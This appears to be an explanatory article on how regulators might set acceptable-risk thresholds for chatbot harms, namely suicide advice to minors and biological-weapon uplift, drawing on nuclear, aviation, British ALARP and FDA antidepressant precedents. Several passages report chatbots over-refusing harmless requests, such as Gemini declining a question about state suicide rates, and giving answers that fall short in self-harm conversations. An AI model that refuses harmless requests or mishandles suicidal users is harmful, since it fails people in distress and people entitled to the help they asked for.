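# Acceptable-risk thresholds for chatbot harms: suicide advice to minors, biological weapons, and who should set the limits

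## What an acceptable-risk threshold is, and why chatbots need one

An acceptable-risk threshold is a limit on how much harm, and how likely a harm, a decision-maker will accept from an activity in exchange for its benefits. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have used such limits for decades. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language, have no agreed limit, although their developers decide how much risk to accept every time they release a new model.

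Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot to several hundred million people, and its staff know from testing that some of its answers will be bad. A few of those answers will go to teenagers who are thinking about suicide, and a few may go to someone who hopes to make a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway, it accepts some amount of both risks, whether or not anybody has written the amount down. OpenAI conceded in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in rare cases its model "may not behave as intended" when users talk about self-harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that companies that deploy such systems "necessarily accept some level of risk". It found no sign that companies at the time had clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

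A limit of zero would rule out releasing any useful chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain some indication of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 messages in every 100,000. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of the messages with such an indication and 99% of those without. It will catch 49 or 50 of the 50, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the others. A company that made its chatbot decline every flagged message would turn away about twenty harmless messages for each worrying one, and some of the people who sent the worrying ones would have been better off with a reply. This is called over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a request that was harmless or that it would have helped to answer. Making the detector flag fewer messages reduces over-refusal but lets more dangerous conversations through. Every company chooses some balance between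 the two, and a limit written down before the test results arrive is harder to adjust to fit them.

### Two harms

Suicide advice to minors harms one person at a time, but chatbots have many opportunities to give it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. That figure covers users of all ages and doesn't measure how many received harmful answers or died. The article also mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided their teenage son towards suicide. Such allegations don't establish how much the chatbot contributed, which is often the hardest thing to determine.

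Biological attacks, by contrast, are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites a Georgetown University researcher who says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, but an engineered epidemic could kill millions. When the article came out in early 2026, no one had used AI to help carry out an attack.

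Later evidence is closer to the harm, but it still includes no known mass-casualty case to count. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions a person arrested for planning an attack after consulting AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons work. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm.

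Suppose chatbots contributed to 100 suicides a year and also created a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people. The expected toll, likelihood multiplied by deaths, would be 100 a year for each. After ten years, the suicides would have left about a thousand bereaved families, with inquests and lawsuits, while there would be a 99.9% chance that no attack had happened.

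The same is true of real estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) put the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI systems reached certain skills and nobody added safeguards. If those chances held steady, a decade would pass without such an epidemic about 98% of the time at the lower figure and about 90% at the higher one. A regulator could therefore learn very little about which figure was right from ten years without an epidemic.

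The two harms are worth studying together because an authority that relied on counting victims would miss the risk of a biological weapon, while one that looked only at catastrophes would miss the suicides. Regulators in other industries face a milder form of this problem, and Koessler and colleagues note that many of them keep separate limits for the death of an individual and for an event that kills a group.

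### Risk, severity, baseline and proxy

Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, injuries or money lost. It can also refer to a step towards harm, such as somebody acquiring a weapon. Acceptable risk is the level that a decision-maker allows to remain, given the benefits and the burden of reducing it further, even if nobody is happy with that level.

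Before chatbots existed, teenagers died by suicide and a few people tried to make biological weapons. The baseline is the level of harm that would occur without the chatbot, and the risk added to it is usually what matters for a threshold. For biological weapons, the related term is uplift, which means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Koessler and colleagues insist that added risk be expressed in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people to begin with.

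How risky a new model appears depends on the baseline a company chooses. It can compare the model with a world that has no chatbots, or with one in which competitors' chatbots are already available. The second comparison makes almost any single release look harmless, since a determined user could go elsewhere. If every company reasons this way, the total risk can rise while each reports that it added almost none. Koessler and colleagues raise a version of this worry about competitors' future systems, namely that each firm might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

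A risk threshold also needs to specify the period and countries it covers, and whether it counts a death when the chatbot was one influence among several. A twelve-month window would suit a company's planning cycle, but it could miss harm from a biological weapon, which can take several years to make.

Deaths are hard to attribute to chatbots and, for biological weapons, mostly hypothetical, so in practice people use proxy measures, which are countable things that stand in for the harm. Examples include the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning and a model's score on a test of laboratory knowledge. A proxy can change without a matching change in the harm. For instance, more users may disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot because its responses have become more supportive, and the proxy could rise while deaths fell.

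### Four kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model, or imposes duties based on it. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Chatbots also need a fourth kind, the failure-rate threshold, which limits the share of test or real conversations in which the chatbot answers wrongly.

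The table gives an example of each for both harms. The entries marked "invented" are illustrations and no authority has adopted them.

| Kind | Suicide advice to minors | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | The same figure |
| Capability threshold | Invented: a model that can sustain a companion-like relationship for months triggers age checks | Adapted from Righetti: with the model's help, ten percentage points more science and engineering graduates can complete a demanding virology task |
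| Failure-rate threshold | Invented: wrong answers in at most 5% of difficult test conversations with simulated teenagers | Invented: at most one in 1,000 test requests for weapons help gets past the safeguards |
| Risk threshold | Invented: at most ten added deaths a year among users under 18 | Adapted from Koessler and colleagues: at most 0.01 percentage points of added yearly chance that an attacker acquires a weapon |

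The measurements lower in the table are harder to make but closer to what people care about. Anyone with the training records can check a compute threshold in an afternoon, but the same number has to serve for both harms because the amount of computation has no particular connection with either. Koessler and colleagues treat it as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. A limit on added deaths, at the bottom of the table, addresses the harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate those deaths reliably.

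Capability thresholds suit biological weapons much better than suicide. The biological danger grows with the model's skill, so it makes sense to test for that skill. Anthropic reasons this way about its own models. Tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it had released the newest of them with tighter restrictions on biology questions.

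The problem is different with a suicidal teenager, because a chatbot that is able to respond well may still respond badly, for example late in a long conversation. Greater skill might even help. A failure rate measures this problem more closely, and companies already publish figures that could be used to calculate one. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

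The other 9% of answers fell short of the standard. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also didn't say what score would count as passing. To turn a failure rate into a threshold, somebody has to decide which rate is too high and what happens when a model exceeds it.

In biology, a safeguard's failure rate is meaningful only alongside a measure of what the model can do. Letting through 1% of dangerous requests matters little if the model can provide only what is in a school textbook, but it could be intolerable if the model can provide expert help.

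### Estimating a risk and judging it

The word "threshold" conflates two questions. The first is how large the risk is, which is a matter of evidence that better studies can in principle settle. The second is how much risk is too much. That depends on what people value and on who gains and who loses, so no study can settle it.

Righetti's report on bioterrorism estimates risk to inform high-stakes decisions, but it does not make those decisions. Its central estimate is that the AI skills in question, without further safeguards, would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Two readers could accept every number in the report and still disagree about releasing the model. One might think that faster medical research would save more lives than would be lost, while the other might object that the people who die in an epidemic never agreed to that exchange. More laboratory data would not resolve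 their disagreement. Similarly, a chatbot might talk some teenagers through a suicidal crisis and make things worse for others, and someone has to decide whether lives saved can offset lives lost when the product contributed to both.

Koessler and colleagues divide the judgement into three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and which way to lean when the estimates are uncertain. The last matters a great deal here because Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths in the scenario with AI help runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Whoever sets the threshold has to choose how cautious to be, since the estimate doesn't determine whether to act on the middle or the top of that range.

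Separating evidence from judgement is useful, but the measurements themselves also involve value judgements. OpenAI reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so even a simple failure rate depends on someone's decision about what counts as a bad answer. Experts from AI companies, nuclear power and aviation discussed thresholds at an international summit in Paris in 2025. They described them as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, acknowledged that numerical limits can hide how much of the answer is a value judgement.

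The same gap appears in one of the few public statements proposing a single regulator for both harms. On 2 February 2026, Max Tegmark testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark wanted independent experts to approve AI products before sale, as they do in other industries. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the first safety standard would be that chatbots "must not greatly enhance suicide risk in kids". Later standards would keep products off the market if they can "teach terrorists to make bioweapons".

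The standard on suicide is a risk threshold. The word "greatly" implies that some increase is tolerable, but Tegmark did not say how much. The standard on weapons is a capability threshold, and read literally it allows no teaching at all, however unlikely it is that a terrorist would ask or succeed.

Proving that a chatbot is safe is also difficult. Tegmark called in his opening statement for a law barring companies from releasing products unless they proved that the products would not make bioweapons for terrorists, but added that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence Number 025*, 2026). David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, had told the same hearing that current tests can reveal danger in an AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, a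 regulator that required proof could not approve any chatbot, so it would have to decide how much doubt to allow before it could approve one.

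## How regulators of aircraft, reactors and medicines chose a level

Regulators in older industries approve products every year without proof that they are safe. To decide how much risk to allow, some regulators compare a product's risk with risks people already bear, and some set a maximum failure rate. Others set two limits and make companies reduce any risk that falls between them, or weigh each product's benefits against its harms. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and that companies have to demonstrate that they meet it.

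### Comparison with risks people already bear

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an article in *Science* called "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk". He assumed that a society's long-run behaviour reveals which risks it accepts. For activities such as driving, flying and hunting, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and measured the benefit by what people spent on the activity or earned from it. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from ones imposed on them.

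People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, so tolerating a risk doesn't necessarily mean they find it acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and the respondents thought the existing risk from many of them was too high.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless based its safety goal on such a comparison. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and two months later the NRC's expert advisers recommended numerical goals. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the agency held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and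 adopted the final policy in August 1986.

The commissioners first set the goal that a nuclear plant should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health", then quantified it. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. They applied the same percentage to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Americans at the time had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit on prompt deaths was about 5 in 10 million a year.

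The commissioners chose 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. Many industry commenters wanted 1%. The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, though they said a higher figure would not necessarily be significant. They also changed whose risk was averaged. The drafts had counted cancer deaths among everyone within 50 miles of a plant. Cutting this to ten miles made the goal stricter, because people who lived farther away and faced little danger no longer brought down the average.

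The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 version because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It promised to keep them very low by other means. A limit on biological weapons would have to cover the same kind of risk, which depends on what a hostile person decides to do. Even for accidents, the NRC did not let the goals be the only basis for licensing a plant. Its staff used them mainly to judge whether the regulations were strict enough.

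### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators set a limit on each dangerous failure of an aircraft's systems. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities through which European regulators once coordinated their rules, gives the derivation:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight-hours.
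2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. New designs should do no worse.
3. Nobody could check a design against that total until they had analysed every system together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely.
4. They gave each of the 100 an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion per flight-hour.

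The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same figure, which its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces to the standards for Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. Regulators first based the figure on a past accident rate and a round guess. Decades of service have since shown that aircraft designed this way are acceptably safe, and the FAA has kept the figure for that better reason.

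Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The limit is about one per 10 million flight-hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and about one per 100,000 flight-hours for one that could cause physical distress and perhaps injuries.

A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. With rare exceptions, an aircraft's design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer says that failure is. The FAA will also reject a calculated probability of one in a billion if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. It warns that its probability limits apply only to hazards that can be controlled statistically, and that they are not targets for the accident rate.

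Aviation regulators do not assign probabilities to some hazards. The JAA did not apply its method directly to software, because nobody could tell how many errors, or what kinds, remained after testing. Manufacturers instead had to follow a prescribed development process, which is stricter for software whose failure would do more damage. The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on flight crews' mistakes. A chatbot is software, and much of its risk depends on what its users do, so the best-known number in aviation safety excludes the two things a chatbot regulator would most need to estimate.

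### Two limits and the duty in between

British regulators chose two limits. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE published the guidelines in 1988, invited comments and revised them after another inquiry.

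In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that members of the public should face at most a tenth of that from any single large plant, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE considered a risk of 1 in a million a year, about that of being electrocuted at home, broadly acceptable, and thought it unreasonable to consider further improvements below this level if they cost money. For new nuclear stations it adopted a tougher benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year, which the second inquiry had proposed.

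HSE's two limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, refer to the chance that a particular person dies in a given year. Koessler and colleagues give them "per plant-year", which a reader could take to mean the chance that the plant kills anybody. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by it. The plant is at HSE's limit, yet it will kill about one of them each year. If the limit applied to the chance of killing anybody, a plant at the limit would kill someone about once in 10,000 years.

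When a product is as widely used as a chatbot, a small risk to each user can still cause many deaths. If 100 million teenagers used one and each faced an added risk of death of 1 in a million a year, the risk to each would be broadly acceptable by HSE's standard, but about 100 more would die each year. HSE discusses the total harm to society separately for this reason, although its main concern there was a large nuclear accident.

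Between the limits, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE calls a risk in this band "tolerable", meaning that people live with it for the sake of the benefits and expect the company to keep it under review and reduce it where it can. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, makes clear that the risk is tolerable only if the company does this, so getting below 1 in 10,000 is not enough.

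The test for when to stop reducing a risk comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if it can show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

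A company applying the test first adopts whatever its industry already recognises as good practice. It then lists further measures and estimates how much each would cost and how much risk it would remove. Suppose a chemical plant has 5,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of being killed by it, which makes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A new containment system would halve the risk, preventing 1.5 deaths over 30 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £3 million. The system costs £5 million, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the company would probably still have to install it, because £5 million is not grossly disproportionate to £3 million. HSE has never set a single ratio above which a cost counts as grossly disproportionate, and a company and an inspector can disagree about it in good faith.

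This makes ALARP flexible but hard for outsiders to check. Behrens and Özcan point out that two nuclear sites can reduce risk in different ways, so the British nuclear regulator has to judge each one individually. It reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, which the operator has to keep up to date. The method also favours whoever knows the costs, usually the company.

In 2001 HSE extended the framework to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, after a consultation that drew over 150 responses. By June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

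### Weighing benefit against harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs each medicine's benefits against its harms and sets no maximum death rate. A cancer drug that kills one patient in 100 may be worth approving if it saves twenty others, while the same death rate would be intolerable in a hay fever tablet. FDA reviewers consider how serious the condition is, how well existing treatments work, what benefits and harms appeared in trials, and whether warnings or restrictions could reduce the harms. Since 1962, companies have had to show that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it.

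Trials designed to detect a drug's benefit are often too small to detect a rare harm, so regulators keep weighing benefits against harms after approval. The closest precedent for suicide advice from chatbots is one such later review, of antidepressants that helped some depressed children and may have made others suicidal.

In June 2003, British regulators advised doctors not to prescribe the antidepressant paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, after the manufacturer submitted trial data that suggested more suicidal behaviour among those who took the drug. The FDA then gathered trials of other antidepressants. Companies had recorded possible suicidal events inconsistently, so the agency asked experts assembled by Columbia University to reclassify them without knowing who had received a placebo.

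The FDA pooled 24 short trials of nine antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had an event that experts classed as suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No patient died by suicide.

The absence of suicides in the trials reveals little about the risk of death. When an event happens to none of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If about 2,300 of the patients took a drug, the trials could not rule out one suicide in every 770 patients treated, a disastrous rate for a widely prescribed medicine, or a reduction in suicides. The FDA would have needed trials many times larger to compare deaths directly, so it used "suicidality", meaning suicidal thoughts and behaviour together, as a proxy.

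The choice of proxy affected the answer. Tarek Hammad, Thomas Laughren and Judith Racoosin of the FDA published the analysis in the *Archives of General Psychiatry* in 2006. In the events that the experts had classified, the risk on the drugs was 1.95 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). But many of the trials had also used questionnaires that asked about suicidal thoughts at regular visits, and the scores on those items showed no increase. The trial data weren't enough to tell whether patients on a drug had more suicidal episodes or were more willing to mention them between visits.

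There was also little evidence of benefit. Only 3 of 15 trials in depressed children had shown that the drug worked better than placebo, and fluoxetine (Prozac) was the only antidepressant with FDA approval for depression in that age group. In September 2004 two advisory committees jointly heard from bereaved families and researchers and voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. They advised against banning the drugs for children, because some patients could benefit. The FDA followed this advice in October. It put the 4% and 2% figures on the label and told doctors to watch patients closely, especially in the first few months. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults up to age 24.

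A later estimate was more favourable to the drugs. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues pooled 27 trials in *JAMA* in 2007 and found that 61% of depressed young patients improved on an antidepressant, compared with 50% on placebo. Across depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, the drugs added 0.7 percentage points to the rate of suicidal thoughts or attempts. At those rates, giving 1,000 depressed patients an antidepressant instead of a placebo would lead to roughly 110 more improving and seven more having suicidal thoughts or attempting suicide. Many doctors would accept that trade-off, but the estimate leaves out deaths, which the drugs could have increased or reduced.

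#### The dispute over the warning

Prescriptions fell after the warnings, and some researchers argued that young people had died as a result. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2007 that prescriptions of the main class of antidepressants for young people had dropped about 22% in both the United States and the Netherlands. Youth suicide rates had risen 14% in the United States between 2003 and 2004, and 49% in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2005.

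In the United States, the FDA did not order the boxed warning until October 2004, and critics pointed out that prescriptions for minors had barely changed that year. Most of the drop in prescriptions came in 2005. The warning could hardly have caused deaths that happened before doctors reacted to it, though earlier publicity might have played some part.

Christine Lu and colleagues had better data for a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, which followed 1.1 million adolescents in 11 American health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among these adolescents was 31% below the pre-warning trend. A category of hospital and emergency visits that the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts was 22% above its own earlier trend. They detected no change in suicides. Catherine Barber and other Harvard researchers objected that the stand-in missed many attempts and included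 other events, and that national data on self-harm showed no similar rise.

In a 2024 review in *Health Affairs*, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and been followed by more suicide attempts and deaths. Their case is strongest on treatment, since several studies with different data found that prescriptions and diagnoses fell, with little sign that doctors monitored patients more closely, as recommended on the label. Their case is weaker on deaths because youth suicide is rare and has many other causes, so a change in trend after 2004 can't be attributed to the label with much confidence.

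The FDA had randomised trials with thousands of patients, yet twenty years later researchers still disagree about whether its decision increased or reduced deaths. The trials measured the drugs' effects on the patients who took them, so they could not show what would happen to children who went without treatment because a warning had frightened their parents or doctors. A regulator that made chatbots refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers would have the same gap in its evidence unless it also followed the teenagers who were turned away.

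### Who has to show that a risk is significant

When the FDA ordered a warning about antidepressants and suicidality, its rules called for a warning once there was reasonable evidence of an association with a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug was the cause. Other American regulators face a heavier burden of proof because of a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, a chemical in petrol that causes leukaemia.

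The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit on airborne benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one more likely than not left workers facing a "significant" risk.

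Stevens said that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of death from cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He left OSHA to choose a level between the two. The agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had to estimate the risk.

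The first illustration gives the risk for one drink, and the second for regular exposure. Someone who drank five glasses of the water a day for 70 years would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of dying from it. If all 227 million Americans of 1980 drank that much, about 400 would die each year. A risk that sounds negligible per drink could be a substantial public health problem, and so could a chatbot failure rate that sounds negligible per message.

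Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the decision put the burden of scientific uncertainty on workers, because the agency could not act on a danger that nobody could yet estimate, however serious it might turn out to be. Later events partly support him. OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working lifetime would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. The risk had been far above one in a thousand all along. OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, seven years after the court struck it down.

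In effect, whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is poor. Under a rule like the one for new medicines, a company that could not estimate its chatbot's contribution to suicides would have to keep it off the market, whereas under the benzene rule, a regulator with the same poor evidence could not restrict it.

### What chatbots lack

Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features. Three differences make the older sectors' numbers especially hard to apply to AI.

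Aviation regulators could start from a record of failures, measured in accidents per million flight-hours, and HSE could start from decades of workplace deaths. Nuclear regulators had few accidents to count, so they estimated the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, and the chains of events by which those failures could combine. According to the NRC, no method for doing this existed until a 1975 study, about two decades after regulators began judging whether reactors were safe enough. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and nobody can list all the ways a conversation might go wrong.

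Chatbots also change too fast for evidence to accumulate. When the FAA accepts that a failure is extremely improbable, it assumes that the manufacturer will follow the approved design and that airlines will follow approved operating and maintenance procedures. A modification requires a new assessment. OpenAI's update to GPT-5 improved its answers in difficult self-harm conversations, so measurements of the old version no longer described the product. Another update could make the answers worse.

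Finally, a reactor makes electricity and an antidepressant treats a short list of conditions. The NRC could compare the risks of nuclear power with those of generating the same electricity from coal, and the FDA could ask whether depressed children were better off with a drug. A chatbot helps with homework, writes software and talks to people in distress, and Koessler and colleagues count this range of uses among the main arguments against using risk thresholds for AI. A regulator that weighed suicides only against the benefit to distressed teenagers might restrict those conversations and leave the rest of the product alone, but almost any number of deaths could look small when weighed against the chatbot's benefits to all its users.

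## Measuring the risk of suicide advice to minors

How much a chatbot's answers add to suicides among minors depends on how many minors at risk show some sign of it in conversation, whether the chatbot recognises the danger, how it answers, and whether the answer changes what the minor does. Researchers have tested chatbots' answers many times, but they have only rough figures for how many minors at risk ask, and almost none for what happens afterwards.

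### How many young people ask

Ryan McBain, a health economist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21. According to Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, compared with 13.1% in a similar survey for 2024. Most of these users (63.3%) had not discussed it with anyone, so if a chatbot missed a warning sign, probably no parent or doctor knew about the conversation and could correct the mistake. But mental health advice includes help with exam nerves and break-ups, and the oldest respondents were adults, so the 19.2% figure does not measure how many minors are at risk of suicide.

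OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure is closer to the group that matters, but OpenAI did not say how many were minors. It called the figure an initial analysis that could change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. Such conversations are so rare that a small change in how the company detects them can greatly change the count.

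Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 also wouldn't give a reliable yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people came back every week, to 62 million, if they were different each week.

### What OpenAI's compliance figures measure

OpenAI calculated the compliance rates of 77% and 91% for its two versions of GPT-5 by scoring their answers against guides it had written. The guides describe the features of sensitive conversations and what good and bad replies look like. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors also wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach.

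OpenAI measured the improvement in two other ways. Clinicians compared 630 answers and found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated that the rate of answers falling short in real conversations had dropped by 65%. The automated test implies a similar drop of about 61%, from 23% of answers to 9%. The comparisons use different conversations and different older models, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the chatbot improved, but much weaker evidence of how good it had become.

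OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a narrower test, in which a language model checked whether each answer included anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. The share of answers that passed rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on prompts about the intention to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on prompts seeking instructions. About one in nine answers to the hard prompts about instructions still broke OpenAI's rules. Because the test looks only for forbidden content, a curt refusal could pass it and still leave a suicidal teenager worse off.

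#### How often clinicians disagree

Some of the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians would occur by luck. Suppose two clinicians each approved 80% of answers completely at random. They would still agree on 68% of them, since both would approve 64% and both would reject 4%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

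A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If OpenAI's clinicians approved about 80% of answers, their kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor. If they approved half, it would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair" but did not give the approval rate, so outsiders can't calculate kappa.

Differences in how strictly clinicians grade matter more when checking a model against a threshold than when comparing two models. A strict clinician and a lenient one could both see that a new model is better than the old one, because each applies the same standard to both models. But they could still disagree about whether the new model fails 5% or 15% of the time, and therefore about whether it meets a failure-rate threshold.

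#### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong sum

Multiplying the 9% of test answers that fell short by the 1.2 million people could greatly overstate how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails each week, mainly because the test conversations were deliberately hard. That calculation gives 108,000 people. If the failure rate in ordinary conversations were 5%, the number would be 60,000, and if it were 0.1%, it would be 1,200.

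The two figures also have different units, because the 9% is a share of graded test conversations and the 1.2 million is a number of people. Some of those people may have several conversations in a week and get dozens of replies in each, so the number who ever receive a bad answer could be higher than the product of the two figures. But an answer can fall short of OpenAI's standard without doing harm, for instance by omitting something useful.

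The 65% improvement in real conversations doesn't resolve this, because OpenAI published the size of the drop without the rate before or after it. Publishing those two rates, with separate figures for minors, would do more to narrow the estimate than another test on difficult cases. Researchers with access can also audit real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* covers 20,000 of them, all with a chatbot built for mental health support.

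### What outsiders found in 2025

McBain and colleagues published the best-known outside test in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists rated the risk that somebody could use an answer for self-harm. The researchers used these ratings to group the questions into five risk levels, with a question about which American state has the highest suicide rate, for example, in the very low group. As McBain explained in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, they then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each, which produced 9,000 responses. They recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or declined.

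None of the three chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level of risk, but they were much less consistent at the intermediate levels. According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025), ChatGPT answered 78% of the time at the high level and 73% at the low level, so its answer rate hardly followed the clinicians' ratings. Gemini declined even the question about state suicide rates, a clear case of over-refusal.

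Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot responds to that wording, but it adds no new questions. The 30 questions covered five levels, an average of only six per level. A consistent change in a chatbot's responses to one of those six would move its score for that level by about 17 percentage points, so the five-point difference between ChatGPT's two scores could easily come from the choice of questions.

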